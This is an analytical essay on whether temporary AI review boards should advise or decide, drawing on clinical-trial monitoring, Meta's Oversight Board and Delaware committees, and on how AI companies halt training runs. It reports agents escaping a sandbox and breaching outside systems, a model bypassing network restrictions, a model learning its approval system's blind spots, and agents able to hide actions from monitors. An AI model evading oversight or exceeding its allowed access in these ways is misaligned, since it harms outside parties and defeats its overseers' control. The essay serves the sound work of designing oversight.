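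Each committee works under a charter. In 2005, a British-led research group called DAMOCLES published a widely used charter template in The Lancet. It covers membership, conflicts of interest, meetings, confidentiality and voting, which the sponsor and the committee should ideally settle before the trial begins. It also lists possible recommendations, such as continuing as planned, stopping early, ending recruitment for one group of patients, or extending the trial. One of its suggestions is that the committee should not routinely tell the sponsor how its members voted, because a split vote could reveal that the results were close.

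A typical meeting has an open session, in which the sponsor's staff can discuss matters such as recruitment, and a closed session, in which the committee compares the treatment groups. Under the FDA's 2006 guidance, generally only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports should see those comparisons. (This FDA is the drug regulator and has no connection with the FAA.)

Much of the committee's influence comes from this sole access. In a blinded trial, the sponsor doesn't know which treatment is doing better, so it has no results to cite against a recommendation to stop. If it disagrees, the DAMOCLES template suggests a meeting at which the committee may have to reveal the confidential data, and the sponsor could then argue with the committee knowing what had worried it. At an AI company, by contrast, managers usually know more about a model than their advisers do, and can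 answer a warning with facts the advisers have never seen.

Regulators and ethics committees can also stop a trial, so ignoring a safety warning is risky. On 2 December 2006, Pfizer announced that it was ending a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Two days earlier, its chief executive had publicly praised the drug's prospects. The trial had about 15,000 patients, and its monitoring board had found 82 deaths among those taking torcetrapib with an existing drug, against 51 among those taking the existing drug alone. The board could not force Pfizer to end the trial, but Pfizer would have found it very hard to keep giving patients the drug.

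### Stopping rules fixed in advance

A committee's second source of influence is a rule, written before anyone sees the results, that sets how strong the evidence must be to stop the trial early. Statisticians express this strength as a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two treatments were equally good. Researchers conventionally accept a result if p is below 0.05, which gives a useless treatment a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference.

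Checking a trial's data more than once raises the chance of a false result, because a random fluctuation has more opportunities to cross the significance threshold. If a committee tests at the 0.05 level halfway through a trial and again at the end, that chance rises to about 8.3%. The O'Brien-Fleming rule, published in 1979, avoids this by requiring much stronger evidence early in the trial.

The rule uses z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (how much the difference would typically vary by chance). With two equally spaced looks, z must reach about 2.80 at the first and 1.98 at the second. The first limit is the second times the square root of two. These limits correspond to p-values of about 0.005 and 0.048, and together they keep the overall chance of a false result at 5%.

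Suppose a trial compares a new heart drug with an older one in 2,000 patients, 1,000 in each group. The committee reviews the data when it has complete results for 500 patients per group, and again at the end.

| Look | Deaths on older drug | Deaths on new drug | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 500 patients per group | 60 | 40 | 0.035 | 0.005 | Continue |
| Second, 1,000 patients per group | 115 | 88 | 0.046 | 0.048 | New drug reduces deaths |

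At the first look, the new drug seems to have prevented a third of the deaths, and a company that could see the figures might want to stop and declare success. Under the rule, the committee continues, because early differences of this size often shrink. With 60 deaths on the older drug, the first look would have crossed the limit only with 34 or fewer on the new one. By the final look, the difference has shrunk to slightly under a quarter, but there is enough evidence to trust it. Adding the first look lowers the final limit only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.048.

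Committees usually treat such limits as strong guidance rather than binding rules. They may recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence than they would require for benefit, or continuing past a limit to learn about side effects. But because the charter set the limits in advance, it is hard for the committee to lower the standard to please the sponsor, or for the sponsor to claim that the committee invented a stricter one after seeing a result it disliked.

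AI companies could use the same idea because repeated testing creates a similar problem for them. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If its developer can repeat the test until the model passes, and each attempt is independent, the chance of a false pass is almost 10% within two attempts and about 40% within ten. A review board could therefore fix the number of attempts and the passing score before the first test, and require the developer to report every attempt.

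The comparison with clinical trials is limited because a trial usually has one main question and a clear outcome, such as death, while an AI model can be dangerous in many ways, some of which nobody has thought to test for. Statistical limits do not protect against an unknown ability, or against a model that behaves better because it recognises the test. A company also cannot be blind to its own model as a sponsor can be blind to a trial, because its engineers use the model every day. But it can let outside evaluators write some of the tests and keep the questions and results from the development team until the review board has reached its view, which would give the board important information that the company lacked.

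## Should a temporary board advise or decide?

A clinical trial's monitoring committee can manage with only the power to advise because it alone sees the results and a regulator can step in. Reviewers at an AI company usually have neither advantage, so the case for letting them decide whether a model is released is stronger than it is in medicine. But giving a temporary board that power is awkward, because its members may have left by the time anyone knows whether they were right.

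### The case for letting the board decide

Managers have a stake in release, because a launch brings in money and a delay may let a competitor get ahead. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The employees wanted governments to prepare ways to slow the whole industry; they were not asking for review boards with vetoes. But an executive who receives a board's warning a week before a launch is under the same pressure.

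The best reply is that an unsafe release also hurts managers, through lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI held back a model in September 2026, and there is no public sign that a board forced it to. This reply is persuasive for ordinary faults, such as a chatbot that insults people, but weaker for catastrophes. A company can't lose more than it is worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit, so even honest and careful managers who weigh only the company's gains and losses will take more risk than the public would want.

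Another argument for decision rights is that a company can ignore advice with few consequences, as Axon did with its ethics board. Publicity and resignations can make advice harder to ignore. Schuett and colleagues add that employees can threaten to leave and shareholders can pressure the company, but still consider binding decisions a more credible commitment to safety. Publicity is especially unreliable for a temporary board, which may not publish anything until after the launch it objected to.

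A short term also leaves little time to build influence. Schuett and colleagues write that an internal board without enforceable powers depends on good relationships with management, or with the directors if it means to oppose management. A standing adviser who loses one argument may win the next, once managers have seen that the earlier warning was right, but a 90-day board may be there for only two or three releases. The company can partly compensate by appointing people with established reputations, although seniority helps more with getting a meeting than with changing a launch date.

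Finally, a decision right lets managers commit themselves before the pressure starts. The title of Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the sirens when he heard them sing. An executive may sincerely want a board that can say no while no product is ready, then find good reasons to treat its view as one opinion among many once the product is finished and a rival's launch is a week away.

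### The case for advice only

Directors remain legally responsible for the company, and shareholders who think a release was reckless will probably sue them rather than the scientists on a temporary board. It seems unfair to make directors answer for a decision that other people made. When OpenAI announced its Expert Council, it said that it remains responsible for its own decisions, which fits this view.

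This is a good argument against giving outsiders the final say, but not against giving a review board the power to decide. If the review board is a committee of directors, the people making the decisions are legally responsible.

The more difficult objection is that members leave before the consequences arrive. If a board approves a model on day 80 and the model first causes serious harm a year later, nobody on the board has to face the users or repair the damage. Former members also don't have to explain to employees the revenue lost to a needless refusal. This could make them too cautious, because people remember disasters better than the benefits lost to a delay, or too lenient, because they hope for another contract. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board with substantial powers would itself need oversight, and suggest that a central "meta oversight board" might supervise several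 boards.

Managers also change jobs, and may collect a bonus for the launch before they leave. A temporary board can reduce the problem by publishing signed reasons for each decision, so that its members' reputations remain tied to their decisions after their term ends. The objection also applies to boards that advise, but it is stronger against boards that decide, because a bad recommendation takes effect only if someone else accepts it.

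Members may also lack technical knowledge, and part-time members lack the hours to acquire it. A board that misreads a test could stop a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Supporters of decision rights can answer that refusing a model takes less knowledge than repairing it. The company has to explain why the model is safe, and a careful layperson can often notice when the explanation skips a question. But looking for gaps won't expose an explanation that is fluent and wrong, and a board that can't check such an explanation needs more knowledgeable members whether it advises or decides.

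The most serious objection to giving a board a veto is that it can make staff withhold information. Managers have more reason to keep facts from a board that has more power. An engineer who knows that an ambiguous result could stop a launch might describe it in the most favourable terms, or not run the test at all. The same engineer might talk freely to a board that can only advise.

Making a board advisory doesn't guarantee that staff will be candid with it. DeepMind's health reviewers could only advise, and some of them reportedly came to question their access to information. A veto can also draw out information. If a model can't launch until the board has a complete safety file, the managers who most want the launch have the strongest reason to finish the file. This works better for missing documents than for doubts that staff never wrote down, so a board with a veto needs private interviews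 even more than an advisory board does.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can bind

The Oversight Board is the best-known case of outsiders who can bind a technology company, and by July 2026 it had issued more than 200 binding decisions. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos, want AI companies to learn from it. They want overseers to have secure funding and the power to make binding decisions, and they want companies to respond publicly to the overseers' advice. They also want members to serve fixed, staggered terms, to be removable only for cause, and to apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. Yoshino and Lemos are recommending their own institution, although they concede that it is "far from perfect".

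The board's binding power is narrow. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), members can order Meta to remove or restore a post, or to reverse a decision such as putting a warning screen over it. Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. For identical content in a similar context, Meta only has to examine whether applying the decision is feasible. The board's opinions on policy are advisory, and it has no powers beyond those in the charter, so it can't stop Meta from launching a product or changing its rules.

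In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration without consulting the Oversight Board. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, a coalition of more than 250 advocates and organisations then called on the members to resign together, saying the board had "no real power". The co-chairs answered that they would keep issuing binding decisions, as well as recommendations that Meta had to respond to. CNA reports that the board rebuked Meta that April for acting "hastily". The board could still overrule Meta on an individual post, as the co-chairs said, but its charter tells it to judge posts by Meta's own policies and values, and Meta had just rewritten the policies.

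A similar board at an AI company could order the company to stop its chatbot from giving a particular answer, but could only comment on whether to release the model. Meta may have been willing to make decisions about single posts binding because they are easy to carry out and reverse, whereas holding back a model can cost months of revenue. Yoshino and Lemos accept that content moderation differs from AI governance, but argue that many of the structural principles apply to both. Their experience is better evidence for public responses to a board's recommendations, which Meta has given for years, than for power over launches, which Meta's board has never had.

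AI companies have shown little public interest in the offer. Bell (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that no company except Meta had publicly engaged the board. The Oversight Board then published an open letter to AI builders, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), on 1 October, two days after six companies signed the Accord.

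### Why Delaware's courts want a committee that can refuse

Company law offers a closer precedent for a temporary body with a final say. Delaware companies form committees to decide what happens to shareholder lawsuits. They also form special committees of directors to consider a single transaction, usually because somebody with power over the company stands to gain from it. The transaction committee's work ends when the deal closes or falls through.

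A leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Kahn v. M & F Worldwide Corp* (2014). The investor Ronald Perelman's holding company, MacAndrews & Forbes, owned 43% of M&F Worldwide. In June 2011 the holding company offered to buy the remaining shares for $24 each, when they had last closed at $16.96. Perelman and two other officers of the buyer sat on M&F Worldwide's board, so there was an obvious danger that the board would accept too low a price.

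The buyer therefore made the deal conditional on approval by a committee of independent directors and by the holders of a majority of the shares the buyer didn't own. The board's resolution let the committee investigate, hire its own advisers, negotiate and abandon the proposal. Under the resolution, the board "shall not approve the Proposal without a prior favorable recommendation" from the committee. According to the National Law Review's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Controller Buyouts Can Be Reviewed*, the buyer also promised not to bypass the committee by making an offer directly to the shareholders. The committee and 65.4% of the outside shareholders approved the deal.

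Some shareholders still sued. When a controlling shareholder buys out the others, Delaware judges ordinarily apply the "entire fairness" test, which requires the defendants to prove that the process and price were fair. In this case the court applied the much more lenient business judgment rule, which defers to informed and impartial directors. It set six conditions for doing so, including that the committee be free to choose its own advisers and "to say no definitively".

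That condition gives the committee bargaining power. A buyer who can go around the committee doesn't need to satisfy it, so its approval is weak evidence that the price was fair. The members may have taken the best terms they could get for a deal that was going ahead anyway. If a refusal ends the deal, the buyer has to offer terms that independent directors will accept, and their approval becomes useful evidence.

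In March 2025, Delaware's legislature relaxed the rules for such deals. Most transactions with a controlling shareholder now need the approval of either a committee or the disinterested shareholders to be protected from claims that directors or the controller breached their duties. A purchase that takes the company private still needs both, unless the defendants show that it was fair. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many observers saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving the state, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in February 2026. Even under the relaxed rules, in section 144 of the Delaware Code, a committee's approval protects a deal only if the board has expressly given the committee authority to negotiate the deal "and to reject" it.

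Managers who want to release a model are in some ways like the buyer. They propose the release, know more about it than the reviewers do, and want it approved. If they can release the model without the review board's agreement, the board's approval is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because members may have settled for modest safeguards on a release they could not prevent.

The two cases differ in the kind of conflict involved. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, excludes from "material interest" benefits that go to the company or its shareholders generally, so a director who wants an early launch because it will raise the share price has no conflict of interest in this sense. The law also provides lighter treatment in court to a controlling shareholder in return for giving a committee a veto. It offers no protection to an AI company that gives one to a safety board, so fewer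 companies will volunteer to do so.

The safety board's question is also harder to answer. Bankers can estimate what a company is worth, even if they disagree, but nobody has a reliable method for estimating the chance that a new model will cause a disaster. The outside shareholders of M&F Worldwide could also vote the deal down themselves if the committee failed them, while the people an unsafe model would harm have no vote on its release.

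### A worked example

A simple invented example shows when binding power is worth having. Suppose 2% of the releases a company proposes are unsafe. Its review board catches 60% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A needless delay does 1 unit of harm, an unsafe release does 100 units, and holding back an unsafe model does none.

Without a board, the expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units per release. If the company obeys every warning, the board prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2 units of harm per release but causes 0.98 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.098 units of needless delay. A board with binding power is therefore worth 1.2 − 0.098 = 1.102 units per release.

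If the board can only advise, and management heeds 70% of its warnings, true and false alike, the company gets 70% of the board's value. Making the warnings binding would gain the company 0.3 × (1.2 − 0.098) ≈ 0.33 units per release.

The result changes if managers are better at telling true warnings from false ones. Suppose they heed 95% of true warnings and only 20% of false ones. Binding power would then prevent the remaining 5% of the harm, a gain of 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06 units. But it would also impose the 80% of needless delays that these managers avoid, a loss of 0.8 × 0.098 ≈ 0.08 units. The company would be worse off by about 0.02 units per release.

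| Arrangement | True warnings heeded | False warnings heeded | Expected cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No board | – | – | 2.00 |
| Advice to undiscerning managers | 70% | 70% | 1.23 |
| Binding decisions | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Advice to discerning managers | 95% | 20% | 0.88 |

A temporary board should advise rather than decide only if managers are very good at telling true warnings from false ones. Even if they reject every false warning, they have to heed about 92% of the true ones to do better than a binding board. They will also find it hard to stay attentive, because only about one warning in nine is true. Outsiders can't easily measure how well managers judge warnings, because heeding a true warning prevents the accident that would have shown it was true.

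The choice also depends on how bad an unsafe release is compared with a needless delay. If an unsafe release does a little over 130 units of harm instead of 100, binding power is better even with the discerning managers. At 1,000 units, the advantage of binding power is about half a unit per release. If an unsafe release is less than about eight times as bad as a needless delay, the company would do better to ignore the board than to obey its every warning. The case for a veto is therefore much stronger for models that could help someone make a biological weapon than for models whose worst likely fault is an embarrassing answer.

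Staff may hide more from a board with a veto, so that it catches fewer unsafe models than an advisory board would. By the same arithmetic, a veto is still better than advice to the undiscerning managers unless the share of unsafe models the board catches falls from 60% to below about 43%. That is a large drop, but it is possible at a company where staff resent the board.

On these figures, if three releases come up during a 90-day term, a temporary board has about a 27% chance of wrongly holding up at least one and an under 4% chance of catching an unsafe one. Even a board that is well worth having will therefore probably end its term with either no interventions or a needless delay. Its record over one term is a poor basis for deciding whether its power was justified.

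### Between advice and a veto

The mildest of the middle forms is "comply or explain". In *Further asked questions*, Meta promises to respond publicly to each of the Oversight Board's recommendations within 30 days. The rule can help mainly by improving management's judgment, because it is easier to write a convincing reason for rejecting a warning when the warning is false. In the worked example, suppose that the duty to answer leads the undiscerning managers to heed 85% of true warnings and 50% of false ones. The value of the board's advice then rises from 0.77 to 0.97 units per release, which closes about 60% of the gap between advice and binding power. The 85% and 50% figures are guesses, and a company determined to launch can always write that it considered the risk and found it acceptable.

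Timing matters more for a temporary board than it does at Meta. Thirty days is a third of a 90-day term, and a company that may answer after the launch can release a model weeks before explaining its decision. For release decisions, the company should answer in writing before the launch, respond to the specific evidence the board cited, and name the executive who made the decision.

A fixed delay lets the board pause the company's plans for, say, 14 days. A false alarm can hold things up only for that long, so a company may accept a fixed delay when it would refuse a veto. The delay suits doubts that a quick test can settle, such as whether a filter works in untested languages. It helps little when the doubt would take months of research to resolve, since the company can wait out the delay.

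The effect of a hold depends largely on what happens when it expires. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had circulated. Under the bill, a government order to halt a model's training would expire after 45 days, and officials would have to prove their whole case again to renew it. The bill concerns courts and regulators, but a review board would have the same difficulty if a launch went ahead automatically on day 15. The charter could instead keep the hold in place until the company delivers the test results the board asked for. That would remove the company's incentive to wait out the hold, but the delay would no longer have a fixed length, and the company would want someone other than the board to judge whether its results were good enough.

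An appeal to the full board of directors provides such a judge by sending the disagreement to the people who are legally responsible. Afterwards, none of them can claim not to have known about it, as Boeing's directors could about employees' warnings. It matters who has to appeal, because the model stays on hold while management appeals against a stop, but it may launch before the directors meet if the reviewers have to appeal against management's refusal to stop.

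The charter can also make a review board's decision difficult to overturn. Under the compromise that Schuett and colleagues describe, directors can override the board only by at least as large a percentage of votes as the board's own majority. If a five-member board votes 4–1 (80%) to stop a release, eight of nine directors would have to vote to overrule it, because seven would be only 78%. The weakness of any appeal to the directors is that they often share management's wish to launch, and the chief executive may be one of them. Keeping executives out of the vote helps, but the remaining directors may still want to launch.

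The strongest of these forms is a rule that forbids any release without the board's written consent. The resolution in the M&F Worldwide case is a good model because it restricted what the directors themselves could approve. A safety version could be a single sentence: "Neither the directors nor management shall release a covered model without the committee's prior written consent."

If a launch requires the board's signed consent, the company can't launch a model until the board acts. A board that can only object has to learn of a launch, meet, and act in time, which is difficult for newcomers who don't yet know where the company makes its decisions. A consent rule is also easy to check, because an engineer who is about to publish a model can ask to see the signed page.

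The main drawback of requiring the board's sign-off is that AI companies update their products constantly, and members who must approve every small change will either delay harmless work or start signing without reading. The charter should therefore define a "covered" model narrowly, for example as one that is new or has shown a dangerous ability in testing, and should let management appeal to the directors if the board doesn't answer within a set time.

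OpenAI's SSC, with its "effective approval right", comes closest to this among the AI bodies whose powers are public. The Accord appears to require less. Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026) says the six companies agreed that independent committees would oversee auditors and safety teams, but it does not list approving releases among the committees' tasks.

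Whether a temporary board should advise or decide depends partly on who sits on it. A committee of directors can lawfully hold a right of written consent, and the worked example supports giving it one for models that could do catastrophic harm. For a panel of outsiders, it is legally safer to grant the right to receive a written answer before launch, to delay the launch briefly, and to take any refusal to the directors while the model is still on hold.

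## What does it take to carry out a decision to stop?

Requiring a board's written consent works well for launches, because nothing happens until somebody publishes the model. But training runs and AI agents continue until somebody stops them. To halt one before it is too late, a board needs timely information, a defined trigger for stopping, a way to reach someone who can and must carry out the order, and a check that this person has done so.

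### Timely information

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had worked together for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board.

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through an improved monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If somebody had received such an alert in July, even a fairly slow decision to stop could have prevented the breach.

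OpenAI's SSC gets its information more slowly than that. When OpenAI reformed the committee in 2024, it promised regular reports on tests of current and future models and on how released models behave. Urgent reports go to managers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a procedure, published by OpenAI on 16 September 2026, under which researchers report cases of misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. If a review board hears only what those leaders pass on, it learns of a problem after they have judged how serious it is. A charter can avoid this by requiring that serious alerts go to the board and the managers at the same time.

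### A defined trigger

A trigger is a condition, written in advance, that obliges somebody to stop. Without one, staff have to debate whether a problem is serious enough to stop for while the problem continues. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that if a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

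On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model met the threshold for critical hacking abilities. If it had waited until then to pause the less secure work, that work could have continued for up to 25 more days. A useful trigger for stopping therefore applies when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out, as well as when it is confirmed.

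A second kind of trigger can come from a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A safety case rests on assumptions, and a charter can require a run to stop as soon as one of them proves false. OpenAI reasoned this way that September after a model reached the live internet, explaining that its safety case had assumed this was impossible.

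### A person who must obey

When a board decides to stop a computer job, an engineer has to stop it, and that engineer normally takes instructions from a manager who may want the job to finish. The charter should therefore name a role, such as the security engineer on duty, whose holder must carry out the board's order without first asking a manager. It should also protect that person from punishment if the board acted on a false alarm.

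This is harder to arrange when the engineer works for another company. Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and built products on its models, shared a Deployment Safety Board with it to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a complaint by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's technology. The company later acknowledged that the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, but said the board had approved them afterwards.

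The Deployment Safety Board's right to approve a model was of little use once Microsoft had a copy and could start a test on its own. Later approval could not protect people who had already used the model. A charter can reduce this risk by counting any test on the public, however small, as a release, and by requiring partners to agree to the same rule before they receive the model.

### A check that the stop took place

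It isn't always obvious whether work has stopped. OpenAI's current system for halting research jobs cuts off a job's access to the model, but the rest of the research process may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A stop may also be partial. When OpenAI held back its largest training run in August, it continued smaller runs and tests. A board that orders a company to "pause training" therefore has to specify which models and activities it means, or it will be unclear whether a small run breaks the order.

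Someone outside the team that carried out the order should do the check. Outside evaluators need enough access and time to do this. In October 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes. A temporary board that receives a similar assurance in its last week should list the fix as unverified and name the person who will test it.

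### Training, internal use, release and released models

A stop order can apply to a model in training, a model that employees use, a planned release, or a model already public. Stopping a training run wastes some computing time and delays research, but engineers can usually resume the run from a saved copy. The decision may be urgent because a model can run code and use tools during training.

Stopping internal use interrupts employees' work. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused employees' use of a new model designed to work for long periods. The model could learn the blind spots of a system that approved its actions and work around them. Customers didn't yet have the model, so a rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to it.

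A public release is the easiest of the four for a committee to handle, because the company plans it well in advance and waiting a few days rarely creates a new danger. Withdrawing a released model is harder because customers may depend on it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models that it serves to customers. The company can also stop a single task. With Astra, if a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. The user then makes the final decision, probably with less information than anyone at the company.

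Some releases cannot be undone. In July 2025, Altman delayed the release of a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone would be able to download. The Greek site Liberal.gr, relaying a TechCrunch report, quotes him as saying that the company could not recall the weights once they were out. A board can therefore stop such a model effectively only before its release.

The SSC's published power to halt covers releases. It would not clearly have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, the long-running model that employees were using, or a model already available to customers.

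### Why a committee that meets monthly is too slow

On 20 September 2026, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which led to confusion about whether it should stop. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

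OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, set out a rule for such cases. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". By that standard, the staff were about two hours late.

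The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But it gives the same job to three teams, each of which may wait for another to act, and "expected" is weaker than "must". The September confusion also suggests that when people rely on an automatic stop and it fails, they may take the lack of a stop as a sign that none is needed. The duty would be clearer if one named person per shift had to stop the run unless the alert was proven false.

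In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction. This would have saved little time in September if staff had still taken two and a half hours to give the instruction. However, Raj reports that a monitoring system can also send the instruction, which removes the human delay. People then make the important decision earlier, when they choose what kinds of behaviour will make the software stop a job. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the company has set the threshold well.

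A part-time committee can't make decisions this quickly. If it meets every 30 days and a problem can begin at any time, there is about a 4% chance (30/720) that a meeting falls within the next 30 hours, roughly the time available before the Hugging Face breach. For a committee that meets every 90 days, the chance is about 1.4% (30/2,160). If staff have only an hour, the chances are about 0.14% and 0.05%.

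Emergency meetings help with slower problems, but even the two days' notice that Meta's Oversight Board normally gives for a remote meeting would have been too long in July. Delaware law would let a committee delegate its powers to one director on call, but that director would have to decide at night about a training run they had never heard of, relying on the engineers who were already unsure. It makes more sense for the committee to approve a rule in advance, let staff apply it, and review their decisions afterwards.

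OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a possible compromise between having engineers decide and having directors decide. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, made the group responsible for a fast-track process for emergencies, but the group's ordinary recommendations have to wait for the company's leaders. The 30-minute rule avoids that wait by leaving the decision to the teams who receive the alert.

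Staff also decide first on less urgent matters, and in November 2026 OpenAI wrote only that their determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the SSC. It is reasonable for staff to decide first, but a charter should list the decisions that must go beyond them. It could require the group to review every decision to continue after a serious alert, because mistakenly continuing is more dangerous than mistakenly stopping and leaves less evidence.

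### Who decided OpenAI's stops in 2026?

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research jobs that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with possible internet access, then reviewed each type before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced this longer pause on 18 August, after it had ended, but kept the largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Forlini describes this pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

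OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack and the early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. The framework already covered the second reason, but the response to the attack depended more on judgment. Altman presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* quotes him as saying "We always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist and a member of the SSC until September 2024, explained the decision to reporters. OpenAI's announcement says only that "we" slowed the pace and doesn't name the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group.

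In September, OpenAI first paused the single run that had reached the internet, then extended the pause to all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It decided to restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing its defences further. Teams of AI agents searched for ways out of the research systems and found several, which the company repaired. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

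Conditions for restarting make it harder for managers to end a pause only because it has become expensive. In this case, however, OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results itself. An independent committee could have reviewed the evidence within those 11 days, but there is no public record of whether the SSC did.

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Of that year's stops, this one best fits the SSC's published power, but the Associated Press report does not mention the committee.

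| Stop in 2026 | What it affected | Who decided, on the public record | SSC's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, reported in July | Internal use | OpenAI; no person named | None stated |
| Research jobs after the Hugging Face attack | Training and testing | OpenAI; no person named | Overseeing the investigation, not the stop |
| Two-week pause, announced 18 August | Training | OpenAI; Altman and Pachocki explained it | None stated |
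| Delay to the first Astra, August | Development and release | OpenAI; no person named | Had power over the release; no vote made public |
| Single run, 20 September | Training | Staff, by hand; no person named | None stated |
| Wider pause, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use | OpenAI; no person named | None stated |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Release | OpenAI; Jain explained it | None stated |

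No public record shows the SSC using its power to order any of these stops. The best evidence that it has ever delayed a model is still the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, which he gave before the attack. He had already raised the general danger in a November 2025 interview, when he wondered whether an agent that read malicious text could accidentally leak data, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. But by 10 September 2026 he had not commented publicly on the year's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered reporters' questions about his position, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

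The committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may have been more active than this suggests. Managers may also have acted sooner because they knew the committee could block a release later. Christiano, who joined the committee on 9 September, described its task as "overseeing risk management" and wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took the risks. That task involves reviewing other people's decisions, so it would not be surprising if managers had ordered every stop. It would be more worrying if the committee had learned of the pauses only after they began and had no say in when they ended.

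### David Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. He praised his former colleagues' intentions but wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he considered unsuitable for more capable AI. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he argues that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

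Robinson cited the failure of an AI "kill switch" to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He thought that he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that the speed of work made this nearly impossible. An internal review board could face the same difficulty, since staff hurrying towards a launch have little time to answer its questions.

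An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The spokesperson also said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

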